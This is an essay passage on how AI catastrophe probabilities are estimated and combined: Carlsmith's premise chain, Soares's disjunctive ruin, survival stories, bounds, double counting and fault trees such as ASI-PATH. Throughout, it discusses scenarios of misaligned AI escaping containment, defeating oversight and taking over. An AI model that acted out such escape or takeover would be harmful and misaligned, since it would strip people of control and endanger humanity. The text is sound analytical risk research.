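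*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) comes closer to testing the multiplication itself. Potash asked seven AI models for the probability of a claim and, in separate conversations, for the probabilities of its parts. He then combined the parts' probabilities using the law of total probability and compared the result with the direct answer. Many of the claims were true only if several smaller claims were all true. The models had to judge the smaller claims from reports by sources of varying reliability, and Potash could calculate the correct probability in every case.

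On average, the direct and combined answers differed by only 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5. Other models were less consistent. Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro tended to give direct answers that were higher than their combined ones, while Gemini 3.8 Flash tended to give lower ones. Neither method was always more accurate. On the questions where Gemini's two answers were furthest apart, its combined answer was closer to the truth 64% of the time. For Haiku and DeepSeek, the direct answers had smaller errors on average. When a problem stated all the numbers and left only a calculation, the models mostly gave consistent answers. Turning words such as "usually" into probabilities, which is also the hard part of Carlsmith's method, gave them more trouble, especially for claims with several connected parts.

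### Conditional questions about AI

The Forecasting Research Institute has asked people to split up their beliefs about AI risk itself. For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues asked three superforecasters and 21 experts on AI and existential risk, in interviews, which events would most change their estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated the chance of each event, and the chance of extinction if it did or didn't happen.

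The researchers used these answers to measure how informative each question was. A question scores highly if people are unsure of the answer and learning it would change their minds a lot. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting websites. The most informative question in the comparison was about AI causing large numbers of deaths and governments responding ineffectively.

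None of this shows that the forecasts are accurate. Only eight people took part, and they made difficult conditional forecasts very quickly. But the project could eventually test for incomplete conditioning, the most serious part of Yudkowsky's criticism. McCaslin and colleagues suggest returning to the forecasters as questions resolve in 2030, to check whether they change their estimates by as much as they predicted. If they change them by more, they weren't fully imagining the events in the questions when they made their conditional forecasts.

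People also disagree about which parts are useful. In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the institute reported that people worried about AI mostly wanted to know about progress in alignment, while sceptics were more interested in lethal technologies and demonstrations of harmful AI behaviour. One possible explanation, from the Effective Altruism Forum post *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization*, is that people who disagree often think in different basic concepts. If so, a set of premises that makes the question easier for Carlsmith might make it harder for someone else. Soares, for instance, gave his main answer using three premises instead of six.

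### Questions with no track record

Researchers can't check estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe against a known answer, as Armstrong could with tobacco. This matters less for the experiments on shortened lists and unpacking, which compared people's answers to different descriptions of the same thing. If two answers are inconsistent, at least one is wrong, even if nobody knows the right answer. These errors probably affect judgements about AI too, since even mechanics made them about cars. They may be larger for AI, because Tversky and Koehler found that unpacking affects judgements of an event's probability more than judgements of how often something happens.

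The improvements in accuracy are less likely to carry over to arguments for AI catastrophe. They depended on people knowing something about the parts, and people know more about some premises than others. There is plenty of data on AI progress to help estimate timelines, but none on how often a trillion-dollar AI disaster leads to permanent disempowerment. The students also estimated quantities such as the number of smokers separately, whereas each of Carlsmith's later probabilities requires imagining a world in which all the earlier premises have come true.

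A direct test of the multiple-stage charge would randomly assign forecasters to estimate either the total risk or the six conditional probabilities. The closest evidence comes from the superforecasters who answered Carlsmith's questions. They gave a higher total than the product of their medians for the six premises, as Yudkowsky would predict, but this could happen even if every forecaster was consistent. A randomized test could show whether splitting the risk into parts lowers people's estimates, but not which estimates were more accurate.

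Forecasters can still check their own answers by estimating the risk both directly and in parts. In Potash's tests, all seven models made larger errors on the questions where their direct and combined answers were far apart, so a large gap is a useful warning even when nobody knows the right answer. This check is harder for people to do properly than for AI models, which can answer each question in a separate conversation. Carlsmith, for example, already knew his six numbers when he chose his three. A small gap doesn't prove that the answers are accurate, because even when the two nearly matched, the models' average errors were equivalent to between 5 and 10 percentage points for a probability near 50%.

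## Estimating survival instead of catastrophe

A chain of premises can lead to survival as well as to catastrophe. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares gives an example in which humanity lives to 2070 only if three things are true:

1. People have at least 20 years to prepare (50%).
2. The technical problem of alignment is fairly easy (75%).
3. AI researchers care about alignment and are competent at it (60%).

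Multiplying gives the chance of survival:

0.5 × 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.225

The chance of catastrophe is then 77.5%, about fifteen times Carlsmith's 5%. Soares chose these numbers as ones that someone trying to be properly uncertain might give, and he says they aren't his own.

An outcome tends to look unlikely if it needs many conditions. Assigning a 50% probability to each of six conditions gives a 1.6% risk of catastrophe if all six are needed for catastrophe, and a 98.4% risk if all six are needed for survival. Carlsmith's more positive wording of his premises still makes catastrophe depend on six things happening, because any one of the reworded claims is enough for safety. Soares wanted him to compare a chain of conditions for catastrophe with a chain of conditions for survival. He feared that Carlsmith's answer depended mostly on which outcome was broken into conditions.

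Carlsmith found the example helpful but replied that humanity might survive without all three conditions. People might cope with less than 20 years of preparation, and a research community that wasn't very competent might still solve an easy version of the problem. Suppose that survival is certain if all three conditions hold and has a 30% chance if any of them fails. The total is then 46%, about twice Soares's figure:

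0.225 + 0.775 × 0.3 ≈ 0.46

The 22.5% leaves out these other ways to survive, just as Carlsmith's 5% leaves out catastrophes that don't need all six of his premises.

### When a catastrophe premise fails

Eli Lifland, who gave Carlsmith's scenario a 30% chance, made a similar complaint in his review. Carlsmith's premises lead readers to ask whether some particular group of AI systems will take over. Lifland thought readers should also ask how likely humanity is to reach a situation where nobody will deploy systems that could take over. He compared the problem to a board game, in which good players look for positions from which they will probably win. For AI, such a position might be one where the main developers have agreed to slow down and are using safer systems to catch dangerous ones.

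The two questions can get different answers because the future can go badly even if a premise is false. Carlsmith gave a 60% chance that alignment wouldn't be much harder, given his first two premises. But if alignment is easy, a dictator could use obedient AI systems to stay in power forever. Companies that pay a little extra for alignment could also lose out to competitors that don't. This is another reason not to treat the remaining 95% in Carlsmith's estimate as the chance of a good future.

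Carlsmith replied to Lifland that estimating the chance of a very good future would be too broad a task, because it would have to cover misuse, disappointing futures without any obvious catastrophe, and disasters unrelated to AI. Lifland accepted that some of this was outside the report's scope, but he still wanted to know which situations would be stable enough to prevent even the obvious catastrophes.

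### Soares's claim that ruin is disjunctive

Soares later published his own list of conditions for survival in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (So8res, 2022), where he put the chance of ruin within our lifetimes at more than 90%. He argued that most possible futures end in ruin and that avoiding it requires more than a dozen things to go right. He was answering some readers who had assumed that he was predicting one narrow kind of disaster.

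Some of his conditions are about the state of the world, such as a leading developer having a workable plan for using AI to keep the world safe and enough time to carry it out. Others are about research, such as noticing every lethal problem early enough to solve it. The rest are about the organisation that first develops advanced AI, which has to tell real solutions from fake ones and stop its technology from leaking. If each condition is necessary, the failure of any one leads to ruin.

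Soares calls this a toy model and doesn't multiply probabilities. He says some conditions can make up for others, since a very good technical solution might reduce the need for international coordination. He also expects the conditions to hold or fail together, because they all depend on how competent humanity is. He says that listing more problems can't push the chance of survival below the chance that he is wrong about humanity's competence.

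An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose survival requires 15 things to go right, and each has an 80% chance when considered separately. If they were independent, the chance of survival would be 3.5%. But suppose there is a 10% chance that humanity is very competent and gets each thing right 98% of the time, and a 90% chance that it is less competent and manages 78%. Each condition still has an 80% chance overall, but the chance of survival is nearly three times higher:

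0.1 × 0.98¹⁵ + 0.9 × 0.78¹⁵ ≈ 0.096

Most of the 9.6% comes from the possibility that humanity is very competent, so Soares's estimate depends less on the number of conditions than on his pessimism about how governments and AI developers will behave. He cites the American response to Covid-19 as evidence for that pessimism.

The post's main weakness is that it asserts this structure without modelling it. Soares says what he thinks has to go right, but he gives few mechanisms and no probabilities for the separate conditions, so readers have to judge by intuition whether each one is necessary. A commenter called titotal also noticed a missing premise, that a rogue AI system would succeed in defeating humanity. Rob Bensinger, who helped edit the post, replied that human reasoning is poor enough for AI to overtake it easily. His example was the board game Go, where only about a year passed between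 AI's first win over a professional and the last time a professional beat the best AI. This is a reason to give the missing premise a high probability, but humans control the electricity that AI systems need, and Go players have no such control over their opponents.

In Alex Lintz's *Three pillars for avoiding AGI catastrophe*, loosely inspired by a conversation with Soares, survival takes a "sufficient combination" of success in alignment research, cautious deployment decisions and coordination between developers, so success in one area can make up for failure in another. This is more realistic than a strict list of requirements but harder to turn into a number, because someone would have to decide how much each area can compensate for the others before multiplying probabilities.

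People who think ruin is disjunctive may seldom publish numbers. Erik Jenner raised this possibility in a forum comment on an essay whose author had looked for explicit models of AI risk and found only Carlsmith's. It could be a coincidence that the one model was conjunctive, or people with disjunctive views may tend not to write down premises and multiply them. If they don't, a survey of published models would make the risk look lower than a survey of opinions would.

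Disjunctive arguments also have their own version of the multiple-stage fallacy, in which someone overrates each of many routes to disaster. Suppose there are six independent routes, each with a true probability of 5%. The chance of at least one disaster is 26%:

1 − 0.95⁶ ≈ 0.26

Someone who judges each route to have a 10% chance gets 47%:

1 − 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.47

The mistake is easy to miss because both 5% and 10% seem modest. It is even easier to miss when an author says only that the case for disaster is disjunctive and leaves readers to imagine the total. But the mistake has a smaller effect here than in a chain. Doubling all six figures here less than doubles the total, while doubling every probability in a six-step chain multiplies the total by 64.

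Sempere (2023), in *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*, explains his unease about risk estimates as high as 80% by 2070. He thinks the risk is important but suspects that people are more likely to discover and spread arguments for danger than arguments against it. If he is right, anyone who counts the published routes to catastrophe and survival will get a count skewed toward catastrophe.

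### Four survival stories

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, start from survival but give it several routes instead of several conditions. They begin with a two-premise argument for doom: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Humanity survives if either premise is false. Cappelen and colleagues describe two ways for each premise to fail, and call all four *survival stories*:

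- *Technical plateau*: scientific barriers stop AI systems from becoming extremely powerful.
- *Cultural plateau*: humanity bans the research that would make them so.
- *Alignment*: extremely powerful systems exist, but their goals don't lead them to destroy humanity.
- *Oversight*: people can reliably detect and disable any system that does want to destroy humanity.

The stories work like slices of Swiss cheese, a common picture in accident prevention. Each slice has holes, and an accident happens only if something gets through all of them. To estimate the risk, Cappelen and colleagues take the chance that there is no technical plateau, multiply it by the chance that there is no cultural plateau either, and so on:

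P(destruction) = P(no technical plateau) × P(no cultural plateau | no technical plateau) × P(alignment fails | no plateau) × P(oversight fails | no plateau and alignment fails)

Estimating each story's chance of failing on the assumption that the earlier ones have failed also deals with overlaps between stories. Cappelen and colleagues imagine someone stranded on an island whom either of two companies might rescue. If both send a boat, it doesn't matter which gets credit. To estimate the chance of rescue, the castaway only needs to know how likely the first company is to send a boat, and how likely the second is to send one if the first doesn't.

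Each story has its own problems. A technical plateau has to last even if AI systems become able to improve themselves. A ban needs agreement among countries and companies that would each gain by breaking it. Alignment requires only that AI systems have no reason to destroy us, but Cappelen and colleagues expect them to compete with people for resources and control. Oversight has to keep working for a few thousand years, which is what "survival" means in their paper. Even a risk of 0.1% a year, independent from one year to the next, would leave only a 5% chance of surviving for 3,000 years. Harms made fun of this sort of calculation by multiplying a century of annual survival chances. It has the same weakness here, because the risk doesn't build up this way if the same oversight methods either work every year or fail early.

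Cappelen and colleagues calculate the result for several imaginary people, each of whom assigns each story a probability of success if the earlier ones fail. They don't settle on probabilities of their own.

| | Strong optimist | Moderate optimist | "Alignment fan" | "Cultural plateau fan" | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | 90% | 50% | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| Cultural plateau | 90% | 50% | 20% | 30% | 10% |
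| Alignment | 90% | 50% | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Oversight | 90% | 50% | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| Humanity is destroyed | 0.01% | 6.25% | 21.6% | 47.9% | 65.6% |

They add a hesitant pessimist, who gives each story between 5% and 25%. The chance of destruction is then between about 32% and 81%. (The paper gives 24% for the lower figure, but 0.75⁴ is 0.32.)

The strong optimist's and the pessimist's estimates differ by a factor of nine for each story and by a factor of 6,561 for destruction. Cappelen and colleagues describe this as a difference over the chance of survival, but that gap is much smaller. The strong optimist puts survival at 99.99% and the pessimist puts it at 34%, about a third as high.

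They conclude that the risk is probably at least 5%, since it takes a lot of confidence to get below that. Someone who gives the two plateaus a combined 80% chance still has to give alignment and oversight a combined 75% chance of saving humanity if both plateaus fail:

0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05

Whether 75% is too confident depends on arguments about AI. In a commentary on the paper, Rory Svarc defended alignment by comparing AI systems to countries, which often have conflicting goals without wiping each other out. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne replied that countries deter one another because they are roughly comparable in power, and people may not be able to deter a far more capable AI. They added that war between countries could well cause an extinction-level disaster over thousands of years.

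Although the paper is about survival, it multiplies probabilities in the same way as a catastrophe chain. Destruction requires four failures, so someone who gives each failure a 50% chance gets a 6.25% chance of destruction, and adding more survival stories lowers the estimate further. Bentham's Bulldog used the same structure to reach 2.6%. Soares's chain gives a much higher risk because it makes survival, rather than destruction, depend on several conditions all being met. Starting from survival therefore doesn't by itself raise or lower the estimate.

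### Missing stories and overlapping ones

In *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe* (2025), a commentary on the paper, Dung argues that the paper overlooks some ways humanity could survive. His example is a world with many superhuman AI systems, most or all of them misaligned, in which any system that tried to take over would have to face the others. That world has no plateau, no alignment and possibly no human oversight. Humanity survives because no single system is strong enough to destroy it and the systems don't coordinate. Dung compares this to the fact that no single human has been able to destroy humanity so far.

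An author could add a final category for "any other way of surviving", which would make the list complete by definition. But Dung points out that this doesn't help people estimate the risk, because nobody can judge the probability of scenarios they haven't thought of. Stretching the definition of oversight to cover rival AI systems doesn't help either if the author doesn't think about those systems when choosing a probability.

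Cappelen and colleagues were happy to add Dung's scenario as a fifth story. If it had a 20% chance of saving humanity after the other four failed, the moderate optimist's risk estimate would fall from 6.25% to 5%. But they weren't sure how safe such a world would be. If the AI systems bargain peacefully, even a minority of aligned ones might secure some resources for humanity. If they fight, or if the aligned systems are weaker than their rivals, humanity may not survive.

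They also agreed "in principle" that their method gives an upper bound on the risk, though they doubted that the bound was much too high. They compared the method to estimating whether a friend will come to a party. A host who has considered illness, a better party and trouble with the babysitter has probably covered most of the reasons the friend might stay away, and it would be odd if the actual reason were completely different.

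The comparison with parties is less convincing because hosts know from experience why guests don't come. In the study by Fischhoff and colleagues, even experienced mechanics gave too little weight to causes missing from a diagram of why cars don't start. People who have never seen a world with extremely powerful AI probably find it even harder to judge how much their list leaves out.

*What are the odds?* (Grossi, 2025) tries to put numbers on the unknown stories. If one unknown story has a 50% chance of saving humanity when the other four fail, the moderate optimist's risk estimate falls from 6.25% to 3.1%. With four such stories, it falls to 0.39%. We can't tell how many unknown stories there are, so Grossi concludes that we may be unable to give a sensible number or range for the total risk, only an estimate that assumes some probability for the unknown.

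He also argues that known stories can depend on one another, which would make the risk higher. Much of the work of overseeing powerful AI will probably fall to other AI systems, and this works only if those systems are aligned. Suppose that someone knows nothing about the four stories and gives each a 50% chance. If half of the chance for oversight comes from methods that need aligned AI, those methods are useless once alignment has failed. The chance that oversight works should then drop to 25%, which raises the risk by half:

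0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.75 ≈ 0.094

With a third kind of oversight, one that works by banning dangerous research, Grossi's total rises to 10.4%.

Grossi's calculation is a useful warning to take the earlier failures into account when estimating each probability, but it doesn't show that 6.25% is too low. In the formula used by Cappelen and colleagues, the probability for oversight already assumes that alignment has failed. Someone who gave oversight 50% with that failure in mind doesn't need to cut it to 25%. The correction applies only to people who chose 50% without imagining the earlier failures. Grossi also admits that spreading probability evenly over unknown options is controversial, and his results change with how he divides up oversight.

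Grossi also argues that a failed attempt at one survival story can make others less likely. After a frightening accident, governments might cut funding for AI research, and a powerful system might still emerge later, mainly by improving itself. Researchers would then have outdated methods for overseeing it. The system might also conclude that people were a threat because they had tried to prevent its existence. An estimate of the chance that oversight succeeds should therefore include worlds where a ban failed as well as worlds where nobody tried one.

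### Using the two methods together

Dung's main proposal is to combine survival stories with the more usual arguments for catastrophe, because they leave out different things. An argument for catastrophe misses other routes to disaster, so it gives a lower bound on the risk. Survival stories miss other ways to be saved, so they give an upper bound. The true probability should be somewhere in between:

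P(the catastrophes described) ≤ P(any AI catastrophe) ≤ P(all the survival stories described fail)

An author can raise the lower bound by describing more catastrophes. Suppose that misaligned AI has a 5% chance of causing one, and that misuse has a 3% chance if misalignment doesn't. The lower bound is then 7.9%:

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.03 ≈ 0.079

Similarly, describing more survival stories lowers the upper bound. Dung hopes that considering more and more concrete scenarios will bring the two bounds closer together. If the lower bound ends up higher than the upper bound, at least one of the estimates must be wrong.

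This logic is sound if every probability is correct and every survival story ends in survival. Cappelen and colleagues' stories don't quite meet the second requirement. In their reply to another critic, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh, they acknowledge that a race to build AI could lead to nuclear war between the United States and China before anyone builds an extremely powerful system. AI development would then have caused a catastrophe even though AI never became extremely powerful. To keep the upper bound valid for all catastrophes caused by AI development, an author would have to exclude this case from the plateau stories or add its probability separately.

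The two bounds also have to be about the same event, so Carlsmith's 5% and the moderate optimist's 6.25% can't be combined to conclude that the risk is about 6%. Carlsmith considers only the period up to 2070 and counts the permanent loss of human power as a catastrophe. Cappelen and colleagues look thousands of years ahead, and they don't count a world as a catastrophe if AI systems are in political control but people still run their own lives. Some futures would therefore be catastrophes by Carlsmith's definition but survival by theirs, and many disasters after 2070 would count only in their estimate.

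Sound probabilities are the hardest requirement to meet. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), experts disagree about the structure of catastrophic scenarios and about the values of the most important parameters. Dung's bounds help with the disagreement about structure, because they allow for missing scenarios. They don't help with the disagreement about values, because a product of guesses is a lower bound only if the guesses aren't too high, and an upper bound only if they aren't too low.

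For example, suppose each of the four survival stories has an 80% chance of failing, given the earlier failures. The chance that all four fail is 41%. Suppose that stories nobody has thought of bring the true risk down to 30%. Someone who is reluctant to sound too pessimistic might give each failure only a 65% chance, which produces an "upper bound" of 18%:

0.65⁴ ≈ 0.18

That estimate is well below the true risk, even though the method ignored several ways to survive. Choosing cautious numbers lowered the estimate more than leaving out those ways raised it.

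Checking whether the bounds cross may not reveal this mistake. The same person would probably also choose cautious numbers for the premises of a catastrophe chain, and might get 7%. A range from 7% to 18% looks consistent but doesn't contain the true figure. The check works best when the errors go in opposite directions, for example when someone imagines disasters too vividly while describing them and is then too hopeful about preventing them. Both bounds also have to come from the same person. If Soares's lower bound is higher than an optimist's upper bound, this only shows that they disagree.

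People can deliberately choose low probabilities for both the premises of a catastrophe and the success of each survival story. This lowers the lower bound on the risk and raises the upper bound, so the range is more likely to contain the truth. Carlsmith got about 0.1% when he used low values for his premises, and the hesitant pessimist's lowest figures for the survival stories give 81%. Even if both estimates were about the same event, a range that wide would include the views of almost everyone in the debate.

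## Double counting when a catastrophe has several causes

Suppose several companies are racing to build powerful AI. One skips its safety tests to save time and releases a system that turns out to be misaligned. People lose control of it, and it causes a catastrophe. This one catastrophe belongs under three of the four categories used by Hendrycks and colleagues: AI race, organisational risks and rogue AIs. They describe a similar case, in which a race and a weak safety culture lead researchers to mistake general progress in AI for progress in safety.

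Listing all three is fine. A road accident can involve speeding, worn brakes and rain, and an investigator should report each of them. Hendrycks and colleagues give no probabilities, so they can't have added any up wrongly, and a section of their paper describes how the four kinds of risk contribute to one another.

Double counting becomes a problem when readers add up the risks themselves. Someone who reads much the same story in three chapters may come away feeling that there are three dangers. Long catalogues can have a similar effect. MIT's AI Risk Repository has 1,725 entries, and *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* notes that many of them overlap.

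The other mistake is to assign probabilities to the categories without deciding which catastrophes each one covers. "A 5% risk from an AI race" might cover every catastrophe in which a race plays some part, only those in which it is the main cause, or only those in which nothing else goes wrong. The case of the skipped tests counts under the first definition but not the third. Under the second, people could keep disagreeing about whether the race was the main cause.

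### Adding risks that overlap

The rule for combining two overlapping risks is called *inclusion and exclusion*:

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

Adding P(A) to P(B) counts the cases where both happen twice, so the rule subtracts them once.

To apply this to the race, suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 50% chance of a race and, independently, a 20% chance that some company builds a dangerously misaligned system. A race without such a system has a 1% chance of ending in catastrophe, through an accidental war between automated militaries. A misaligned system without a race has a 5% chance, because the company takes the time to test it. With both, the chance is 41%, because the company will probably skip the tests.

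| Situation | Chance of the situation | Chance of catastrophe in it | Contribution to the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race only | 40% | 1% | 0.4% |
| Misaligned system only | 10% | 5% | 0.5% |
| Both | 10% | 41% | 4.1% |
| Neither | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| Total | 100% | | 5.0% |

Catastrophes during a race have a probability of 4.5%, and catastrophes with a misaligned system have a probability of 4.6%. Adding these gives 9.1%, nearly twice the right answer. Subtracting the overlap corrects it:

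0.045 + 0.046 − 0.041 = 0.050

If the list also has an entry for organisational failures, most of the 4.1% is counted a third time, and the sum rises to about 13%.

With three categories, the rule is to add the three probabilities, subtract the overlap of each pair, and add back the overlap of all three. A catastrophe in all three categories is then added three times, subtracted three times and added back once, so it counts once. Four categories have eleven overlaps (six pairs, four triples and one set of all four), and few people could give a sensible estimate for each.

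Without the overlaps, we can still put limits on the total:

largest single probability ≤ P(at least one) ≤ sum of the probabilities

(The upper limit is 100% if the sum is higher than that.) Suppose each of the four categories has a probability of 5%. If they all describe the same catastrophes, the total is 5%. If they are independent, it is 18.5%:

1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.185

If no two ever occur together, it is 20%. A careless sum can therefore be up to four times too high.

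Assuming independence barely corrects this, since 18.5% is close to the top of the range. Small independent risks seldom coincide, because they do so only by chance. But the categories in a list of AI risks often coincide because one causes another, as when a race leads a company to skip its tests.

With larger probabilities, the limits can be too far apart to be much use. In the survey by Saeri and colleagues, experts gave catastrophe an average probability of at least 10% in 18 areas, including 21% for cyberattacks and weapons. Eighteen risks of 10% add up to 180%, which can't be a probability. If they were independent, the chance of at least one would be 85%. Without assuming independence, even if we treat the averages as one person's beliefs, we can say only that the chance of at least one catastrophe is between 21% and 100%.

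### Routes and risk factors

A *route* to catastrophe is a sequence of events that ends in one. A *risk factor* is a condition that makes one or more routes more likely without being a catastrophe itself. For example, smoking is a risk factor for both lung cancer and heart disease, so adding the deaths from smoking to the deaths from the two diseases would count some deaths twice.

In the example of the skipped tests, the race is a risk factor. It does no damage until the company releases a dangerous system. In the invented example, the chance of catastrophe is 9% with a race and 1% without one. The race therefore greatly increases the risk, but the figures for misaligned systems and accidental wars already include its effect.

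Some catastrophes do come fairly directly from competition, though, such as the accidental war in the story by Hendrycks and colleagues. Critch and Russell imagine a slower disaster, in which companies that automate everything outcompete those that keep human workers. The automated companies increasingly trade with one another, until they no longer need people as workers or customers. They then use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen. No single company is responsible, and the disaster can happen without any of them skipping a test.

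"AI race" therefore covers both a risk factor and a few routes. An author who wants to assign probabilities should list accidental war and runaway automation as routes, and treat competitive pressure as something that changes the probability of every route. Organisational risks should be separated in the same way, because suppressing safety concerns is a risk factor, while accidentally releasing a deadly virus made with AI would be a route.

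Other items on lists of AI risks are risk factors too. Critch and Russell use the term for misinformation and election interference, which can weaken a society's ability to function. Sienicki and Sienicki call AI systems that speed up AI research a possible "risk amplifier". Faster progress could make AI harder to control, but it could also improve defences, and it is neither necessary nor sufficient for a catastrophe. So it would make little sense to give faster progress its own probability of destroying humanity and add that to the rest.

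### When the combination is worse than its parts

Separate entries can also make the risk look too low. In the same example, someone who considers the race and the misaligned system one at a time might estimate the danger of a race by imagining companies whose systems are safe, which gives 50% × 1% = 0.5%. She might then estimate the danger of a misaligned system by imagining a company with plenty of time, which gives 20% × 5% = 1%. Her total would be 1.5%, less than a third of the correct 5%.

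Her mistake was to leave the worst case out of both entries, not to count it twice. She left it out because each time she assumed that everything else was normal. She can't rely on the upper limit on the total, since it holds only if every catastrophe is included in at least one of the figures.

People who agree on everything in the table could therefore report 1.5%, 5% or 9.1%, depending on whether they leave out the mixed case, count it once or count it twice. Finding out which error is more common would take evidence from actual estimates. To judge whether a total is too high or too low, a reader needs to know how its author handled mixed cases.

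Hendrycks and colleagues give several examples of risks that are worse in combination. Losing control of an AI system would be deadlier if militaries had already given AI control of powerful weapons. Risks can also reinforce each other in a loop. A race speeds up development, which puts more pressure on competitors, who then put less effort into keeping their systems under control.

Safeguards can fail together too. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that protective measures may look separate but rely on the same communications, infrastructure or institutions. If a disaster cuts off communications, engineers can't coordinate repairs, which prolongs the communications failure and makes everything else harder to fix. Someone who estimated the communications failure and the repair delays separately could easily miss that each makes the other worse.

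### Ways to count each case once

One way to fix this is to make the categories *exclusive*, so that no case belongs to two of them. The table does this by giving "both" a separate row. The rows can then be added, and the table also shows that most of the danger comes from the combination. But the number of rows roughly doubles with each new cause. Four causes have 15 possible combinations, and the 24 subdomains of the MIT repository have more than 16 million.

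An author can instead keep a short list and adopt a rule that assigns each case to a single category, which counts each catastrophe once. Critch and Russell's decision tree is such a rule. In the case of the skipped tests, one company is accountable and it expected its system to have a major impact. If the company thought the system was safe, the harm falls under "worse than expected". If it knew about the danger and released the system anyway, the harm falls under wilful indifference.

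But this classification leaves out the race. Critch and Russell classify catastrophes by who was accountable and what they intended, not by the pressure they were under, so a low probability for their category of diffuse responsibility wouldn't show that competition was harmless. Any rule that assigns each catastrophe to a single category makes the total easier to calculate but hides some of the causes. The rule can also be hard to apply, since a company's executives may disagree about how dangerous their system is or avoid finding out.

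The third method is to put the routes in order and estimate each on the assumption that the earlier ones haven't led to catastrophe:

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(not A) × P(B | not A)

If misaligned systems come first in the example's list, they get 4.6% and races get the remaining 0.4%. If races come first, races get 4.5% and misaligned systems get 0.5%. The total is 5% either way, but the figure for misaligned systems falls by a factor of about nine just because they moved down the list. These figures therefore don't measure how important each cause is.

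The method also depends on careful conditioning. Suppose that someone puts misaligned systems first but forgets to change the 4.5% for races. The total is then about 8.9%:

0.046 + 0.954 × 0.045 ≈ 0.089

Incomplete conditioning tends to make the final probability of a chain too low, as Yudkowsky warned, but it makes the total for a list too high, because ruling out one route often rules out much of the next.

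### Fault trees

Fault trees let an author include several causes of the same catastrophe without counting it more than once. The failure to be avoided goes at the top, and the events that could produce it go below. Everything directly beneath an "and" junction has to happen, while any one event directly beneath an "or" junction is enough. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, the first large-scale use of fault trees was the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. The study also used *event trees*, which run in the other direction, starting from an event such as a loss of coolant and branching according to whether each safety system works.

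Probabilities are easy to combine when events are independent, but engineers also have to look for *common causes*. Suppose a reactor has two cooling pumps, each with a 10% chance of failing over some period. If they fail independently, there is a 1% chance that both fail and a 19% chance that at least one does. Now suppose that about half of each pump's risk comes from a power supply they share. The chance that both fail rises to about 5%, and the chance that at least one fails drops to about 15%. Ignoring a common cause can therefore make an estimate too low for a chain of premises, which must all hold, and too high for a list of risks, where any one is enough.

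Here is a small fault tree for AI, using the same invented numbers as before and adding a 1% risk from misuse. AI causes a catastrophe if any of these things happens:

- Someone deliberately uses AI to cause a catastrophe (1%).
- Automated militaries start a catastrophic war by accident (1% during a race, 0% otherwise).
- People lose control of a misaligned system. This requires all of the following:
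  - A company builds a dangerously misaligned system (20%).
  - The company releases it without noticing the problem (80% during a race, because of skipped tests, and 10% otherwise).
  - People fail to regain control in time (50%).

The top of the tree lists three routes joined by "or". The last route is a chain of three premises joined by "and". Carlsmith's six premises could replace these three premises without changing the rest of the tree.

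The race doesn't have a branch of its own. It is a common cause that affects two of the routes, so the easiest approach is to work through the tree twice. During a race, the chance of losing control is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 8%, and the chance of a catastrophe by any route is 9.8%:

1 − 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.92 ≈ 0.098

Without a race, the chance of losing control is 1%, and the total is 2%. Since a race has a 50% chance of happening, the overall risk is the average of the two totals, 5.9%.

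Adding the average risks for the three routes gives 1% + 0.5% + 4.5% = 6%, which is almost the same. But suppose the list also included "AI race" as a fourth route, at 4.9%, the probability of a catastrophe during a race. The sum would then be 10.9%. Nearly all the double counting in this example comes from treating a risk factor as a route, and overlap between routes adds very little.

### A fault tree for superintelligence

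*A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) contains a much larger fault tree, called ASI-PATH. It covers one kind of disaster, in which an AI system repeatedly improves itself until it is far more intelligent than humans, gains enough power to dominate the world, and uses that power to cause a catastrophe.

The upper part is a chain. Six conditions all have to hold:

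1. It is possible for an AI to become superintelligent by improving itself.
2. People build an AI that can start the process.
3. They fail to contain it.
4. They fail to give it safe goals.
5. It doesn't develop safe goals by itself.
6. Nothing deters it from acting dangerously.

Further down, the tree contains lists. For example, people might build the first self-improving AI by designing something new, by copying a human brain in software, or in some other way. Barrett and Baum included "other" branches at several points. These let the tree cover every possibility, but the experiment with car failures suggests people would give them too little probability.

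Barrett and Baum couldn't always tell which kind of junction to use. They weren't sure, for instance, whether any one of four safety measures would be enough to give an AI safe goals or whether developers would need all four. They labelled such junctions "AND/OR?" and suggested giving each possibility a probability. The choice of junction can affect the result more than the probabilities of the events below it. If each measure has a 40% chance of failing, independently of the others, there is a 2.6% chance that all four fail and an 87% chance that at least one does.

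Conjunctions and disjunctions are also easy to confuse. Barrett and Baum write that containment fails if limits on self-improvement fail *or* if people can't contain the resulting superintelligence. In the next sentence, they restate this as requiring both. If each safeguard independently has a 50% chance of failing, containment has a 75% chance of failing under the "or" version and a 25% chance under the "and" version.

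They left probabilities out of the tree because they thought assigning them rigorously would take a lot more research. Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence*, added illustrative probabilities. They looked at three disagreements between the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, and chose numbers to represent each man's position.

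| Condition | Bostrom's position | Goertzel's position | Weight on Bostrom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containment fails | 60% | 50% | 10% |
| People fail to give the AI safe goals | 90% | 40% | 30% |
| The AI doesn't develop safe goals itself | 95% | 50% | 90% |
| Product | 51% | 10% | |

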